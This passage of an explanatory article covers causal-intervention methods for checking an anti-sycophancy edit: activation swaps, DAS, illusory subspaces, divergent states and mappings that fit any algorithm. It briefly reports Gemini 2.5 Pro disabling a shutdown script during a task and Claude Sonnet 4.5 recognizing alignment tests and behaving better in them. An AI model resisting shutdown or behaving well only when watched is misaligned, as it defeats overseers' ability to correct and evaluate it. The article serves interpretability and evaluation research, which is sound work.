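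Suppose instead that all the answer and tone swaps had failed in the edited model. Training might have removed the variable or moved it to another site. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed intervention supports only "not established", and only for the pathway tested. To argue for removal, the experimenter would have to repeat the swaps at other layers and positions.

### When the edit removes a direction

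If the developer had removed a direction *d* instead of fine-tuning, it might seem natural to test the edit by swapping along *d*. But right after the edit, every state has a component of zero along *d*. The swap gives

*h′ = h_base + ddᵀ(h_source − h_base) = h_base*

so it does nothing, whichever explanation is correct. A fall from 60 successful swaps to none would only confirm that the developer had carried out the edit. The test after the edit has to use the whole state or a subspace that the experimenter found independently, for instance by running DAS on the edited model with one set of pairs and testing the result on another.

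A single direction is also unlikely to capture all of a variable such as which answer the user endorses. Eftekharizadeh first tried to find one direction for the option the expert named, but it failed on held-out questions. The cue could name up to seven options, and 20 questions already contained 14 different pairs of them. Eftekharizadeh then estimated a vector for each option and, for each question, used the difference between the two relevant vectors. These differences explained about 94% to 97% of the variation in how the model's internal state changed on the test questions.

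### Erasing a component and replacing it

Removing a direction can also serve as a test, called an erase test, whereas a swap replaces the component along it. If *v* is a direction of length one, the two operations in *What Would Falsify It?* are

*erase: h′ = h − (h·v)v*

*replace: h′ = h + (h_source·v − h·v)v*

Suppose the component along *v* is 5.0 when the expert names option B and 5.2 when the expert names option C. Erasing the B value changes the state by 5.0, while replacing it with the C value changes the state by only 0.2. Most of what the erasure removes is the same for both options, so it carries no information about which one the expert named, but removing it may still disturb the output. Erasing therefore tests whether the output depends on the component being present, while replacing tests whether the output depends on the component's value.

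The two tests gave different results in two of Eftekharizadeh's models. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the component had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, and replacing it had no detectable effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the component had no clear effect, but replacing it had an effect of about 0.05%.

Neither result is good evidence that the explanations draw on the cue. For the larger model, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, then computed a control direction by the same procedure. Erasing along this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. A random direction with the usual statistics of the model's activations did not reveal the problem. For the smaller model, replacement had a larger effect along the cue direction than along either control direction, but it also changed the state roughly three times as much as replacement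 along the scrambled-label direction and twelve times as much as replacement along the random direction.

A developer who removes a "sycophancy direction" could run the same checks. They would compute a second direction from scrambled labels, remove it from the original model, and record how much each removal changes the model's state. If both removals reduce agreement by similar amounts, the labels contributed little to the reduction.

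### What successful steering identifies

Steering vectors leave a similar gap between result and interpretation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say exactly which causal quantity their evidence identifies. A successful steering experiment identifies this:

*p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α*

Here *y* is the output, *v* is the steering vector and *α* is its strength. The "do" means the experimenter sets the state instead of observing it. In words, adding more or less of the vector changes how often the model refuses, agrees or lies.

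Researchers often go further and say that the model represents honesty or has a refusal variable. That would mean *v* corresponds to something the model uses to compute its output. The experiment does not show this, because the vector may mix several concepts, many other vectors may work equally well, and the change may depend on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. To support the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether the vector works on other kinds of input and affects only what it should. Ideally, researchers would also show that a causal abstraction holds.

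If copying a state makes the model refuse, that state is sufficient to change the output under the conditions tested. It may not be necessary, because other pathways may be able to produce the same change. In the invented example, the 93 successful swaps in the original model do not show that layer 16 holds the only copy of the user's answer.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning to claim causation.

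### Variables that come in degrees

So far each user has been either sure or hesitant, but confidence comes in degrees. If the experimenter swaps only between the extremes, they can't tell whether the edited model becomes less agreeable gradually as the user sounds surer or abruptly at some point.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, developed a way to set a graded variable to a chosen value. They collect activation vectors for which they know the variable's value and reduce each to the few dozen dimensions that vary most. A regression then predicts the value from these dimensions. With an ordinary linear regression, the smallest change that moves the prediction from *ŷ* to a new value is

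*z′ = z + β(y_new − ŷ)/‖β‖²*

where *z* is the reduced vector and *β* holds the regression coefficients. The researchers convert the result back into an activation and let the model continue from there.

They tested this on verbs that can appear in two structures, such as "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Verbs differ in how strongly they prefer one structure over the other. The researchers extracted steering vectors from sentences with a given verb and structure, then added them to the model's activations on new sentences. The original verb's preference affected how strongly the vector pushed the model toward one structure. When they reversed each verb's preference value within the vectors, so that 0.8 became 0.2, the relation between preference and effect also reversed. When they gave every verb the same extreme value, the differences between verbs disappeared.

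Zhou and colleagues also found a second graded variable in the vectors, related to how surprising a structure was for its verb. They could decode it with the regression, but the model did not use it when they added the vectors.

In the sycophancy example, the experimenter could set the user's confidence to a series of values and plot how often the model agrees at each one. The line should be nearly flat for the original model but fall as confidence rises for the edited model. The shape of the edited model's line would show how confident a user has to sound before the new mechanism lowers agreement.

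### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

The invented experimenter suspected that tone might matter. Otherwise, they might have mixed the confident and hesitant users. The combined success rate for answer swaps in the edited model, 90 out of 200 (45%), would then have hidden the difference between the two groups.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) deal with such scores by sorting the inputs. As in the earlier BERT study, they look for a large group within which swaps work in both directions, but they require this of only 98% of the pairs. They also train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group. This tests whether the division holds beyond the original sample and can show what distinguishes inputs in the group from the rest.

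In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs passed in both directions. Sorting the inputs produced a group where the hypothesis held, mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. IIA was 90% on new inputs that a classifier assigned to this group using position alone, and 98% with a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features.

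The method can also show that a subspace is less selective than it looks. Li and colleagues applied it to a subspace that multi-task DAS had found for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. These swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so even a subspace with no effect would pass. The training had kept other attributes fairly stable partly by losing most of the information about language.

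Someone still has to propose a hypothesis before the sorting can test it, and most of the hypotheses in the study had only one variable. But an experimenter who sorted the sycophancy prompts this way could have noticed that tone mattered without planning to look for it.

### Whether behavioral tests are enough

A skeptic could say that the developer in the invented example didn't need swaps, because testing the edited model on some hesitant users would have revealed the problem with much less work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supports this view in general terms. The company's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks, and the paper recommends trying the simplest methods first and judging research by measurable success on practical tasks.

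The team's investigation of shutdown resistance is a good example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that requesting the next problem would lead to a shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not examine its internal activity.

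The team also doubts that internal interventions, which would include swaps, give clean results, because other parts of the network can compensate for the change.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind's own account describes a case where ordinary tests did not rule these out. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% misalignment rate on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. After researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Held-out prompts that the model also recognized as tests would probably have given the same reassuring result.

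Behavioral tests make sense as a first step because they are easy to run and will catch many bad edits. Swaps are most useful when two explanations predict the same behavior on every prompt the developer can think of. In the invented example, swaps among confident users showed that the user's answer still affected the model's probabilities, although the model almost never agreed with those users anymore. Google DeepMind counts predicting the result of an internal intervention as a suitable test task, so a developer who accepts its approach can still use swaps when simpler tests don't settle which explanation is right.

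## When a learned subspace has an effect the network does not produce

The experimenter in the sycophancy example copied whole states, which involves no training. To find which part of a state matters, or which direction to remove, researchers often use DAS, which learns the directions that make swaps come out as predicted. A learned direction can change the output even at a site where copying the whole state does nothing, so its effect does not by itself show that the model uses that direction.

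### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a swap along a direction can change the answer even though the model doesn't use that direction. A swap changes the answer only if the base and source states differ along the direction and later layers respond to it. A direction that the model uses meets both conditions, but so can a direction that combines a "disconnected" part, which changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, and a "dormant" part, which would affect the output but doesn't change with the input.

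Suppose a state consists of two numbers. Switching from the base input to the source input adds 1 to the first number and doesn't change the second, so the state changes by (1, 0). The output doesn't depend on the first number and rises by 1 for each unit of the second, so its gradient is (0, 1). Copying the whole state changes only the first number, so the output stays the same.

The next swap is along the direction halfway between the two, *d* = (1, 1)/√2. The base and source states differ by 1/√2 along *d*, so the swap adds (1/2, 1/2) to the base state, and the output rises by 1/2. The swap adds half of the difference in the first number to the second number, which neither input would have changed.

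Real networks have many dimensions where this can happen. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 internal numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on what the layer adds. Makelov and colleagues argue that if one part of a network passes information to another through the residual stream, almost any MLP layer between them will contain a direction that seems to carry that information, even if the layer plays no part in passing it on.

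### The name-completion experiment

They tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John and then has John give something to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". The signal from the subject-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name-mover heads, but earlier research found that it contributed little.

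Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name, once in that MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 prefer "John". They measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the correct name, which normally averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. If it fell by 100%, the two names would be equally likely.

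| Swap | Fall in logit difference | Model predicts the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole state | −8% (a rise) | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without the part that name-mover heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

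Copying the MLP's whole state slightly strengthened the model's prediction of the correct name, while copying only along the learned direction cut the logit difference by nearly half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, even though swapping that part alone does nothing. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part of the learned direction made little difference.

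Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names and sentence templates. The layer also doesn't need to have learned anything relevant for such a direction to exist. The researchers found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

These results could also mean that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position but have opposite effects, so that they cancel when the whole state changes. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for any particular layer. They think it unlikely in general, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts.

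### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they would read as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can also halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%.

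That example is fair, but GPT-2 starts from a much stronger preference. A fall of 46.7% would take its odds from 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a single component that changes the odds this much matters. Still, an experimenter who looked only at IIA would have rejected the MLP direction.

Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model give the wrong city for a landmark. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to reproduce the source's answer, so the experiment again tests the trivial high-level model. The direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

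Their most technical objection concerns the test itself. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a tiny network that stores its input *x* as three hidden units, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged, also changes the output to 5, because it turns the hidden state (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1).

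Wu and colleagues applied the removal test to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap gives an output of only 1.8. The swap keeps 20% of its effect, so by this test the real carrier would count as an illusion too.

This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length of about 0.45. If it is rescaled to length one, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden state and the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger. But the rescaled test can't distinguish the real carrier from the illusory direction in this network. The output is a single number, so removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects it leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and after rescaling both directions get exactly the same score. The GPT-2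 results are better evidence because the MLP there passes on 768 numbers instead of one.

Rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the illusory direction a unit of its own without changing the network's behavior. Wu and colleagues conclude that the original and rotated descriptions are both valid causal abstractions. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network, but reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which researchers have good reasons to treat as separate parts.

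Both groups accept that swapping along a direction can have effects that swapping the whole component doesn't. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-established case of this as "evidence of latent causal structure", a fact about what the network could do. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later published version of the original paper. A developer planning a safety edit mainly needs to know what the network does in normal use. The groups nearly agree on that, since Wu and colleagues also found hardly any information about name position in the MLP.

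Choosing subspaces without considering the effect of swapping them might avoid the problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this by dividing a state into parts that share as little information as possible. The illusory direction and the direction at right angles to it both vary with the disconnected part, so they share a lot of information and the method should not separate them.

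### Why a part can exceed the whole

The illusion is an extreme case of a common gap between DAS and whole-state patching. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for whole-state patching, even though the whole state includes the part that DAS swaps. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether the excess comes from the network or the training method. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training. It transfers whatever the network computed at a site, so its effect is the one the network itself produces there.

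Their explanation starts with an approximation. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the state moves in each direction. To first order, meaning that one ignores the curvature of the output, whole-state patching changes the output by *w*·Δ. A swap along a direction *d* of length one moves the state by *d*·Δ, and each unit of movement changes the output by *w*·*d*:

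*effect of d = (d·Δ)(w·d)*

Now take a full set of directions *d₁*, *d₂* and so on, all at right angles to one another. Their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

*(d₁·Δ)(w·d₁) + (d₂·Δ)(w·d₂) + … = w·Δ*

So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, the halfway direction has an effect of 1/2 and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −1/2, so the whole state has an effect of 0.

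The angle between Δ and *w* determines how large the excess can get. Call this angle θ, and let φ be the angle from Δ to *d*, measured toward *w*. Then

*effect of d = |Δ| cos φ × |w| cos(θ − φ) = ½|Δ||w| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]*

This is largest when φ is half of θ, because the last cosine is then 1. Dividing by the effect of the whole state, |Δ||*w*| cos θ, gives the maximum ratio:

*largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)*

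Suppose Δ has length 2, *w* has length 3 and the angle between them is 60°. Patching the whole state has an effect of 2 × 3 × cos 60° = 3. A swap along the direction halfway between them moves the state by 2 cos 30° = 1.73, and each unit of movement adds 3 cos 30° = 2.60 to the output. The effect is therefore 4.5, or 1.5 times the whole-state effect, and the remaining direction in the plane has an effect of −1.5. At 80°, a swap along one direction can have up to about 3.4 times the whole-state effect. At 90°, patching the whole state has no effect but a swap along the halfway direction still does, the case Makelov and colleagues describe.

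Swapping along Δ or *w* has an effect of exactly 3, and only directions between them have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Taking the difference between average states usually shows no excess, because it gives a direction near Δ. But the cross-entropy loss in DAS reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer with complete certainty, which even whole-state patching seldom achieves. Training therefore still favors a larger effect, which pulls the direction toward the halfway point between Δ and *w*.

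### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical agreement, the sentiment of reviews, facts about cities and name completion. They began with the last layer's output at the last token. Everything that affects the next token passes through this state, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect.

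They trained a single direction for each task and model, using several objectives but the same random starting points. With cross-entropy, the direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they replaced cross-entropy with a squared error that penalizes any departure from the total effect, the direction's effect was typically within 3% of the total. The network, task and starting point were the same, so the excess must come mostly from the objective.

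On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a maximum ratio of about 3.3. The formula also predicted the largest achievable effect from the angle measured before training, with a median error of 2% to 6% in every model except one that limits the size of its final outputs.

They also tried CDAS, an objective that Bao and colleagues (2026) developed for steering. CDAS performs the same swap as DAS, but it is trained to match all the next-token probabilities of the source run instead of making one answer as likely as possible. If the source run gives "Paris" a probability of 70%, the training target is 70%, not 99%. The median effect of CDAS was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. Individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95, so CDAS reduces the excess but does not guarantee an effect of the right size.

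The excess stayed about as large when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt some of CausalGym's agreement pairs so that only the noun's number changed. The original pairs also changed the noun itself, from "senators" to "minister" for example. That might have pushed the output back during whole-state patching, which would make the input pairs the source of the excess instead of the objective. Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either, because the objective pushes the direction the same way for all of them.

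IIA can fail to show the excess because it measures only whether the answer changes. If whole-state patching and a learned direction both switch every answer, both score 100%, even if the direction shifts the probabilities much more.

The excess also affects published rankings. CausalGym scores methods by the size of their effect, and DAS scored far higher than the other methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they fixed this, simple methods such as the difference of means scored about as high as whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored well above whole-state patching, but that doesn't show that it found the variable more precisely.

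### Sites where the whole state has no effect

Earlier in the network, a single site carries only part of the information the model uses, so the experimenter must measure the effect of whole-state patching there. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for 78 of the tasks in six small models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

One prompt was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Its pair replaced "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated", and the two possible answers were "great" and "terrible". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state produced about a tenth of the total effect, while patching only the learned direction produced 86% of it.

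Whole-state patching at one site could miss something that matters only in combination with another part of the sentence. To allow for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also copied each site together with one other region in the same layer and measured what the site added. Even by the more favorable of the two measurements, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,300 sites where DAS did. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but a tenth were above 43%.

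At many of those 4,300 sites, the effect depends on attention. A learned direction can make later tokens attend to a site that otherwise receives little attention, even when copying the whole state would not. Repeating the swaps with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run removed about three quarters of the summed DAS effect at those sites. Across all sites, whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

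Changing the objective helps less here than at the final state. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites in total, but at 3,720 of them CDAS had a significant positive effect that clearly exceeded the whole-state effect. CDAS is trained to reproduce the source run's output wherever the swap takes place, even if the network sends nothing relevant through that site. Training with a squared error toward the site's own whole-state effect kept the subspace's effect close to it, but this requires measuring the whole-state effect first.

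The first-order approximation is also less accurate at these sites. At 4,894 of them, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't rely on the approximation, because the researchers measured both effects by running the model.

### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

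1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or with one other region, whichever gives the site the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no reliable effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

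They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The whole check needs at most five patched runs for each test pair. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the total effect set to 1, it gives results such as these:

| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
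| Final state | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 (a different prompt) | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

The whole-state results suggest that "sweet" ranks above "very" as a place where the model stores sentiment. Someone who saw only the learned effects would probably rank them the other way around.

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't show whether a direction is the right one. In the tiny network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the check. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 would show an excess, 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state, although Makelov and colleagues confirmed by several other methods that the model uses it. A ratio above 1 is a reason to discount the size of the effect, but it doesn't prove that the direction is illusory.

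Whole-state patching also has limits as a reference. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that an effect measured at one site may change when something earlier in the network changes, and a safety edit can be such a change. When they altered a subject-inhibition head in the name-completion circuit, the effect of a name-mover head changed by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size. The effect carried over well in that case, though they call the result exploratory. An experimenter should still repeat the whole-state patching measurement after an edit rather than reuse the earlier figure.

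Using an intervention score to choose among whole circuits carries a similar risk. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that a standard score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's behavior less well above the better one in 13% to 24% of the pairs they compared.

### Removing the wrong direction

A direction that a developer chose because it has the largest swap effect may not be the one that the model uses. Removing it can still stop the behavior. In the tiny network, let *x* be the cause of an unwanted behavior and let the output be its strength. The developer finds the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, sees that swaps along it work perfectly, and removes it. The hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) becomes (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output is

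*2 × (−x/2) + x = 0*

The behavior stops for every value of *x*, but the third unit still holds *x*. The edit has given the dormant second unit a value that cancels the third unit's effect on the output.

This works only while the first unit stays correlated with *x*. Suppose a new kind of input leaves the first unit at 0 while the third still holds *x*. The state then has no component along the direction, so the edit removes nothing and the output is *x* again. If the developer had removed the third unit instead, the output would be 0 on both kinds of input.

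In the sycophancy example, the first unit could record how confident the user sounds, which the model does not normally use in its answer. The edited model would then keep agreeing with hesitant users, as the fine-tuned model did earlier, and testing only with prompts from confident users would not reveal the problem.

Nobody yet knows how often this happens in real safety edits. Makelov and colleagues found that their reasoning extends from swaps to removing a direction, and that some small weight edits that change a fact can work through a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to stop a behavior could act through a route the network doesn't use for that behavior, leaving the original route in place. But they measured only swaps, in models without chat training, so their figures don't carry over to steering or to removing directions.

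A developer can reduce the risk by looking for directions in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, rather than in an MLP layer, which the rest of the network can bypass more easily. Choosing a direction by a method that doesn't reward a large effect also helps. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, the difference between average states had an effect close to that of the whole state inside the network, on the tasks where they could compare the two. Researchers often compute steering and refusal directions this way, which makes those directions less prone to this kind of excess effect. They can still include correlates, because an average difference contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts.

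## Unnatural states and mappings that fit anything

A swap joins part of one state to the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the states that lead to a certain answer fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the disk's edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, about 1.41 from its center.

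In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call these unnatural states divergent. They prove that swapping individual activations will sometimes produce divergent states unless every combination of the activations' individual values is itself a natural state. This condition rarely holds, because activations tend to vary together.

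### Measuring divergence

Grant and colleagues measure divergence in real models with the earth mover's distance. It treats each state as a point and gives the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to turn it into another set. They measure this distance from natural states to patched ones. As a baseline, they also measure it from the same natural states to the natural states that the patched ones are supposed to imitate.

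Grant and colleagues tried three methods. In Llama-3-8B, they added the average difference between two conditions to the model's states, and separately replaced states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. In Alpaca, they repeated the DAS experiment on price ranges. The distance exceeded the baseline every time. They point out that this doesn't invalidate the original findings, because divergence is often harmless.

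For example, if the next layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*, and the swap adds an unnatural part *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then

*W(h + v) = Wh*

and the layer's output is the same as without *v*. Similarly, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 3 to 7 makes no difference, even if 7 never occurs alongside the rest of the state. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. One that leaves the final answer alone may still change an intermediate step, which matters to someone studying that step.

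### Hidden pathways

Divergence is a problem when it makes the network respond in a way that it normally doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a layer computes

*y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄*

and the sign of *y* decides the answer. In every natural state *h₁* equals *h₂*, so the two cancel and the answer comes from *h₃* and *h₄*. The base state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with *y* = 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), with *y* = −1. Copying only *h₂* gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and *y* becomes −1. The swap reproduces the source's answer through a number that has no net effect in normal use.

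Comparing the swap with whole-state patching would not reveal this, because copying the whole state also gives −1. Unlike the dormant directions in the previous section, *h₂* varies from input to input, but only when *h₁* also varies.

Now suppose a negative *y* represents the unwanted behavior, and a developer removes *h₂* by setting it to 0. On the source input, *y* rises from −1 to 2 and the behavior stops. But on an input with the state (0.5, 0.5, −1, −1), the edited layer gives −0.5 and the behavior returns, because the edit did not change its cause. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

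Their main example relies on something more common, units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. The network has three of them:

*u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)*

*u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)*

*u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)*

It answers A if their sum is above zero and B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The intervention adds the average A state minus the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

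| State | *u₁* | *u₂* | *u₃* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works only through *u₃*, which is inactive in every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

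A hidden pathway can also have effects that show up only in another context. In a version of the example with a third answer, C, whose score rises with a separate context value, the first altered B state gives A while that value is below 0.75 and C once it is higher. No natural state would give C when the value is 0.9. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss the change to C.

One possible safeguard is to move the altered state to the nearest blend of natural A states and see whether the effect remains. In the example, both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are silent and the answer is B. This test detects the hidden pathway, but it also rules out the second case, which worked through an ordinary unit. Also, a blend of two natural states can itself be unnatural.

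The paper also describes how to test whether a particular divergence matters. The experimenter finds the natural states closest to the patched one, works out the main directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the patched state that lies outside those directions. They then add this part to many natural states. If the output never changes, they can treat the divergence as harmless, at least in the contexts they tried.

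### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also change how DAS learns its directions. If a swap should produce a state in which one variable has the value *u* and another has the value *w*, they collect natural states with exactly those values and average them. An extra term in the loss then penalizes the patched state for being far from this average or pointing in a different direction:

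*total loss = DAS loss + ε × (½ × squared distance − ½ × cosine similarity)*

In the Alpaca experiment, small values of *ε* reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. The researchers had to write extra prompts because the original data contained few inputs with the required combinations of values.

They then tested whether less divergence makes the directions more reliable. They generated artificial states for ten classes, arranged on a grid of two variables with 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to classify them. This time they replaced the DAS loss with the new term, which they applied only to the directions that carry the variables. The distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The new directions also worked better when they were learned on one group of classes and tested on another group with different spacing.

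Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the unfamiliar classes. But the runs used three different losses, so part of that relationship may reflect another difference between them. The evidence for better generalization comes only from artificial data, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

### A mapping that supplies the answer

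DAS normally looks for directions, so the link it proposes between variables and activations is linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. One can pass the state through any reversible function *φ*, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert the result back into a state with *φ⁻¹*. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if *φ* can be any reversible function, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. Their theorem has five assumptions:

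- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

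The proof constructs *φ* in two steps. Every input has its own state, so *φ* can turn each natural state into a list of numbers, any one of which identifies the input. Each number therefore determines the value of every variable in any algorithm, and the experimenter can label it "*a + b*" or anything else.

The second step defines *φ⁻¹* on the lists that swaps produce, which contain one number from the source and the rest from the base. No natural state has such a list, so *φ⁻¹* can map it to any unused state. The proof uses one from which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts for this pair of inputs. There are always enough of these, because each output has uncountably many states and there are only countably many swaps.

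The network that adds three numbers can be tested with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (2, 4, 9). If the swapped variable is *a + b*, the predicted output is 6 + 3 = 9. A different algorithm computes *a − b* first and then adds *2b + c*, which also gives the correct sum. If the swapped variable is *a − b*, the predicted output is −2 + 7 = 5. One choice of *φ* makes the network output 9 and another makes it output 5, so both algorithms pass every test. In each case, *φ* produces the predicted output by sending the network into states it never reaches naturally.

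### Perfect scores from untrained networks

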